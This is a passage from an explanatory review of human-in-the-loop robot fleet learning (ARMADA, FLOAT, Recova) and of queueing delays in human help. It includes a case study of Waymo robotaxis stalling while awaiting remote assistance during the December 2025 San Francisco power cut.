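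The system chooses that point from the scores it has already calculated. It picks the latest timestep at which the score was at most a fifth of its value at the alarm. If the scores were 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, with the alarm at the last one, the limit would be 0.06 and the robot would go back to the third step.

ARMADA rewinds only the arm, so somebody has to pick the marbles up off the floor. A remote operator can't do this, so ARMADA needs a person within reach of every robot. Fleet-DAgger counts this kind of repair separately, as a hard reset with a fixed length. The ARMADA paper doesn't report how long the resets took, or whether its figures for human intervention include them.

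### Detection accuracy and the comparison with Sirius

Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on four tasks with a real robot arm: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each task had three stages of 30 attempts, with retraining between stages. FLOAT's average accuracy was nearly 95%. The best earlier method they tried, which raises an alarm when the policy's successive plans disagree, scored more than 20 points lower. A third detector, trained only on embeddings from successful attempts, raised alarms in a large share of the attempts that succeeded.

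Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed attempts with an alarm and the share of successful attempts without one. An alarm at any time in a failed attempt counts as a detection, even one raised after the cup had tipped and the marbles had rolled away, so the 95% is a poor guide to how often the warning came early enough to prevent the damage. An alarm long before anything went wrong would also count if the attempt failed later. The researchers therefore added a step-by-step measure of false alarms, since a detector that keeps raising them would slow the whole fleet.

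False alarms matter more as the robots improve. Suppose a detector flags 95% of failures and correctly ignores 95% of successes. If 50 attempts in 100 fail, it raises about 48 correct alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. If only 5 in 100 fail, it raises about 5 of each, and half of the operator's trips are unnecessary. A fleet with a good policy therefore needs a detector with a much lower false alarm rate than a fleet that is still learning does.

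The paper also compares ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier human-gated method from the group that later built Sirius-Fleet. In Sirius, a person watches the robot constantly, and training gives extra weight to that person's corrections. Over three rounds, ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, or about 31 more successes in 120 attempts. This gain was more than four times that of Sirius, so Sirius gained less than 6.5 points. The abstract incorrectly describes this ratio between the gains as a more than fourfold increase in success rate.

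Most of it came from hanging the mug and folding the towel, where Sirius hardly improved. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rewinding. When a mug falls off the holder and lands on its side, even a person finds it hard to finish the task by steering the arm, so the correction teaches the policy little. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they weight the data and in who decides when to step in. A version of ARMADA without rewinding would have tested the explanation more directly.

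ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3% over the same rounds, more than twice the reduction with Sirius. But ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, since rewinding adds to the human's work in the first round. The comparison also leaves out the time Sirius's supervisor had to spend watching between interventions, so ARMADA's saving in total human time may be larger than the intervention rates suggest.

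### When a busier operator counts as a gain

In a separate trial, three robots folded towels at the same time, each surrounded by a different set of distracting objects. They worked for 20 minutes, the policy was then trained on the results, and this cycle ran three times. For comparison, a single robot followed the same schedule in one of the three scenes. Yu and colleagues then tested every policy in a new, fourth scene. The policy trained with three robots adapted faster.

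They also found that people spent more than twice as long intervening with three robots as with one over the same 20 minutes. Yu and colleagues present this as a success in the paper, because a busier operator supplies more corrections to learn from, and they also describe higher "human occupancy" as a benefit on the project page. Under the burden formula, the extra intervention time would count against the system.

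Which view is right depends on what the operator would otherwise be doing. During training, the operator has already set aside the 20 minutes. With one robot, they spend part of that time waiting for something to go wrong, and with more robots they can spend more of it making corrections. When the fleet's job is to fold towels, corrections take time the operator could spend on other work, so a fleet that keeps its operator twice as busy is worse unless it folds more towels or soon needs less help.

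Occupancy is a risky measure even for training, because false alarms also keep an operator busy. A better measure would be the improvement in success per minute of human help. The trial can't isolate that improvement, because the three-robot policy had both more corrections and more varied scenes. Using three robots in the same scene, or moving one robot between three scenes, would have separated the two effects.

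The figures also suggest that the robots may have had to wait for help. If three robots each needed as much help as the single one and none had to wait, they would need three times as much intervention in total. If the actual ratio was only slightly above two, waiting could explain the shortfall. In the queue model, an operator who is busy 40% of the time with one robot is busy 87% of the time with three, or 2.2 times as much. Differences between the scenes could explain the shortfall equally well. The paper reports how long the help lasted, but not how long the robots waited or how many operators served the three robots.

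### Recova: recovering before calling

A more direct way to save an operator's time is to have the robot fix some of its own failures. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; the first author is a different Liu from Sirius-Fleet's) trains a task policy to do the job and a recovery policy to repair the scene. The recovery policy follows a short instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down", which can apply to any task where the same problem occurs.

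Some of the preparation happens in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workstation. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, builds the twin from the robot's recordings and attempts the task in it. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the problem and develops a way to fix it. It produced 25 of these recovery skills for the four tasks on real robots. The system can thus encounter many failures in simulation before anyone has to clean up after a real one.

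On the real robots, a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the cameras. Help comes in this order:

1. The task policy attempts the task. Every 10 seconds, the monitor compares recent images with the starting scene and reports whether the robot needs help and, if so, which repair.
2. If something has disturbed the scene and the recovery policy has trained on that repair, it gets one attempt of up to 50 seconds. Once the monitor confirms that the scene is usable again, the robot returns to its home position and the task policy makes a new attempt.
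3. If the recovery policy hasn't trained on that repair, or its attempt fails, the robot returns home and a person demonstrates the repair.

Recova hands control straight to the operator in two cases. If the robot has stalled but the scene is intact, there is nothing to repair, so the operator demonstrates the task. After two interventions in a row, the operator demonstrates the full task on the next attempt, even if the recovery policy made both repairs. This prevents the robot from repairing and spoiling the same scene indefinitely. The operator can also take over at any time, so Recova isn't purely robot-gated.

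Recova trains its task policy on successful attempts and human demonstrations of the task, and its recovery policy on human repairs and the robot's own confirmed repairs. If a failure is new, the monitor proposes a new instruction, and the person's repair becomes the first training example for that instruction. After training, the robot can attempt that repair itself, so one call for help can make later calls unnecessary. Fleet-DAgger has the same aim, but Recova adds a second policy to learn the repairs.

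Handling failures this way takes up the robot's time. A failure happens on average five seconds before the next check, and the monitor takes a median of 4.5 seconds to respond. The task policy keeps acting throughout, so the robot typically works for nine or ten seconds after the failure. A failed recovery adds 50 seconds of movement and up to five checks of the repair, for each of which the robot stands still for a median of 5.5 seconds. Nearly a minute and a half may therefore pass between the failure and the call to the operator. The operator is free during that time, so the delay is worthwhile when operators are scarcer than robots.

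### Fewer takeovers

Liu and colleagues tested Recova on workstations with two arms each. The tasks were packing a pencil into a box, stacking rings in order of size, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials per task.

| Policy | Pencil box | Rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on real-robot experience | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 23.8 |
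| After training | 70 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 77.5 |
| After training, with recovery skills | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training the task policy on successful attempts and human demonstrations. Recovery skills added 10 percentage points, or 8 more successes in 80 trials. A difference of that size could be due to chance, although success rates rose on all four tasks. The gain was largest for the pencil box and the rings, where one misplaced object blocks everything that follows. A recovery also lets the task policy start again from the home position, and the study did not compare recovery skills with simply returning the robot home and trying again.

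The researchers tracked human takeovers over four rounds on one task, drawing a tile. People took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the last. The share of episodes the task policy completed rose from one in eight to six in seven. The trend is clear, but seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needed anyone. If it still needed a person in a quarter of episodes, it would go seven episodes without a takeover about 13% of the time. The count also leaves out episodes the operator discarded.

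In a later 14-minute session with all four stations running, the task policy finished 22 of the 31 episodes, and a person was still in control for 11% of the combined station time, or about 6 of 56 station-minutes. Liu and colleagues had one operator supervise all four stations during parallel collection, so that person was steering for about 44% of the session. This is a little less than the 51% in the ThriftyDAgger user study, which had one fewer robot.

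At the same rate, nine stations would take up all of one person's time, and the queue would become long well before that. The 44% also leaves out part of the work. Each station has its own pair of control arms and a display that turns red when the robot needs the operator. The operator has to notice the display, get to the station and work out what went wrong, and also has to reset scenes. Getting to the station would count as switching delay in the burden formula, but the reported share of human control doesn't include that delay.

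### What the robots did while they waited

Neither the Recova paper nor the ARMADA paper shows how long robots waited for a person. Recova's chart of station activity comes closest. It separates the task policy, the recovery policy and human control, but puts waiting and resets in one category, so a station that is idle because the operator is busy elsewhere looks the same as one where the operator is laying out tiles for the next attempt. The ARMADA paper has no equivalent chart.

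The queue model gives a rough estimate of waiting time. With four stations and an operator who is busy 44% of the time, an average of 0.19 stations would be waiting, or about 5% of station time. This assumes that the operator reaches each station instantly and only has to steer. If walking and resets doubled the time per call, the operator would be busy about 71% of the time, and stations would spend about 15% of their time waiting. Liu and colleagues could check this from their session logs, which record which controller is acting and when it changes.

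Recova's robot waits safely because it returns to its home position before a person helps, so a slow operator only reduces output. ARMADA's robots stop where they are when the alarm is raised and rewind as part of the help. In both systems, damage is more likely before the call for help, while the policy is still acting after something has gone wrong. Extra operators would shorten the queue but not this period, which depends on how quickly the detector recognises the failure.

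## Robotaxis waiting for remote help: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A robotaxi that waits for help at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, whereas a robot arm that waits in its home position only loses output. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many driverless taxis from Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, stopped in the street while they waited for remote staff to respond.

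### How the backlog formed

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns crossing. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests came in "a concentrated spike" that delayed the answers.

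In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave the times:

- From about noon, some traffic lights were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions because they are designed to wait for the answer before crossing.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It had begun returning cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

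Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set at about that time, which may have made the junctions harder to interpret, and the streets were also filling with traffic.

Waymo was slow to release figures. At a regulator's conference on 9 January, its representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the filing showed that 829 Waymo cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it.

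That is about two long stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later hearing (SFCTA (2026)) mistakenly reported the stops as "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo also points out that the count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so the number caused by unanswered requests is unknown. Even if unanswered requests caused all of them, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings involved a long stop. A fleet can therefore cross most dark junctions without a long wait and still overwhelm its remote staff.

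### What the stopped cars blocked

Some cars stopped before the junction with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them, as Fortune (2025) reported. The city's transport agency collected 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes these cases:

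- A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building.
- A third stood in the way at the substation fire itself, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in.
- Stopped cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, one of which caused a delay of 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. The backlog therefore also delayed the people trying to move the stopped cars.

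The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides doesn't remove cars from the street, and a car on its way to a depot may have to cross several more dark junctions.

### What remote staff do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their driverless vehicles. Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, replied that its remote agents don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to a free agent with the right training. The agent might check whether a passenger has left something behind, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software can accept or reject the advice, and it does all the steering and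 braking. The agent is then free to take another request.

A Waymo agent who confirms that a junction is clear supplies a single judgement, whereas a supervisor in imitation learning supplies actions for a policy to copy. An agent can also suggest a path, but the car may change or reject it. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

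Whether the answers help to train the driving software isn't public. McNamara wrote that Waymo logs all interactions, audits them regularly and uses recordings of real events to train new agents, but didn't mention training the software on them. The trucking company Aurora reviews its recorded sessions to improve its product, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, which could mean anything from redesigning a screen to retraining a model. A confirmation would teach a policy little about how to drive, but many confirmations could help it learn when it doesn't need to ask. Waymo's cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. McNamara credits improvements to the software, but doesn't say whether the answers contributed to them.

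About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. Entrepreneur reported a fleet of nearly 4,000 by August 2026, which would be about 57 cars per agent if staffing had not changed. On average, an agent's advice arrives "a matter of seconds" after the request. Little of that time is connection delay, which has a one-way median of 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad (Waymo, 2026).

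McNamara also wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. A slow answer does no harm in those cases, but at dark junctions the cars waited for confirmation. The average response time over all requests is therefore a poor guide to the delays that matter most in a power cut, and Waymo gave no worst-case figure.

The published figures don't fully explain the delays either. If each answer took ten seconds, 70 agents could answer one request from each of the 829 cars in about two minutes. Longer waits would require slower answers, fewer suitable agents or repeated requests from the same cars. The figure of 70 also dates from two months after the power cut, and those agents had to serve the rest of the fleet too.

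### A hundred requests at once

In the queue model for one person and three robots, each robot was assumed to ask for help independently of the others. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that makes one of them ask for help is likely to make others ask too. On the evening of 20 December, the power cut put hundreds of them in such a situation.

Suppose five agents each need one minute per request and 100 requests arrive in an hour. The agents have 300 minutes between them and 100 minutes of work, so they are busy a third of the time. How long the cars wait depends on when the requests arrive:

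| | Evenly spread | At random times | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that have to wait | 0 | about 3 | 95 |
| Average wait before an agent starts | 0 | about half a second | 9.5 minutes |
| Longest wait | 0 | usually under a minute | 19 minutes |
| Agents' time spent answering | 33% | 33% | 33% |

(The middle column uses the standard formula for a queue with several servers, in which the length of each answer varies around one minute.) When all the requests arrive together, the agents answer five each minute. The last five cars wait 19 minutes for an agent and get their answers after 20. Including the minute for the answer, 95 of the 100 cars stand still for at least two minutes, long enough to count as a stop in Waymo's filing.

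Staffing for average demand fails here because the average is the same in all three cases. Waymo plans staffing using projected trips and records of requests by city and time of day. Those records should predict demand well on an ordinary Saturday evening, but they include few evenings when a third of a city loses power.

An intervention budget like ThriftyDAgger's wouldn't prevent the surge, because it limits how often each robot asks over time, not how many ask at once. If 829 cars each ask independently at 1% of timesteps, about eight ask at each timestep. The fleet could keep to that 1% average for months and still have hundreds of cars ask within a minute.

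A real surge also lasts longer than an instant. If ten requests a minute arrive for half an hour, the five agents fall behind by five requests a minute. The backlog reaches 150 and takes another 30 minutes to clear after the last request. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended the service.

A robotaxi that waits in the street can create more work by trapping the ones behind it. In the queue model, by contrast, waiting limits the backlog because a waiting robot can't make another request. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A priority rule like Fleet-DAgger's, which scores each robot on its own state, wouldn't account for which cars are blocking others.

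### Remedies and their costs

**Reserve staff.** In the example, answering all 100 requests within five minutes would take 20 agents. Answering them within two minutes would take 50, each busy for 3% of the hour. Sharing agents between cities makes a reserve cheaper, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect cars in Phoenix. Sharing wouldn't help if a faulty software update affected the whole fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director said that the company can increase remote assistance to match demand. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

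**Fewer cars on the road.** The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that it should have done so earlier. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The drawback of withdrawing cars is that people lose a means of transport during an emergency, sometimes because of a false alarm. Withdrawing them also works best before the backlog forms, because cars already on the street still have to get off the road.

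**One answer for many cars.** If the 100 requests came from ten junctions and one answer could serve every car at a junction, the five agents would finish in two minutes instead of 20. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. But a shared answer can repeat a mistake across many cars. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it incorrect information. That mistake affected one car, but a mistaken answer for a region could affect every car in it, for instance at junctions where police are directing traffic or the power has just come back. Answering junction by junction, with a time limit, would reduce this risk but take more of the agents' time.

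**Wider permission to proceed.** Waymo's updates also let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests for confirmation. This remedy takes the least staff time, but its safety depends on how often an agent's answer changes what the car would have done. The check mostly adds delay if agents nearly always agree with the car, but removing it would lead to crashes if they often stop the car from making a dangerous crossing. Markey asked each company how often its vehicles request help and how often the human input changes the driving plan. All seven refused to say how often their staff step in, and Waymo described the data as a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks Waymo removed were useful.

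The harm from a backlog also depends on where the cars wait. Aurora's trucks are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their request for help. A city street may have no free space, but a car that stops before a junction does much less harm than one that stops inside it. Waymo told the city that it now has a triage system for prioritising operational problems. Stopping before junctions and triaging problems could both keep an ambulance from getting stuck behind a waiting car, though neither shortens the queue of requests.

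### Later incidents and rules

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco's traffic, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED (2026) reported that more than 30 of them blocked the event's only parking area for hours. As in the power cut, the cars had a shared problem, but neither report lists a backlog of requests as a cause. A flat battery, like a hard reset, needs someone on the spot rather than a remote agent, so a company preparing for a surge needs reserve crews in the city as well as reserve remote agents.

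California has tightened its rules since the power cut. By July 2026, a state law required companies to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The limit does not apply to requests from cars. Regulations of April 2026 also set licensing and training requirements for remote staff, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports, and allow the Department of Motor Vehicles to restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours. There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, and the senator's office (2026) has announced a bill on the qualifications and location of remote staff and on connection delays.

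Companies must now also report when a driverless car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars were involved at once. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a car as immobilised only if someone had to retrieve it or drive it away, so a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes, gets remote help and drives on doesn't count. By that definition, Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 long stops on 20 December. The utilities regulator collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject such claims.
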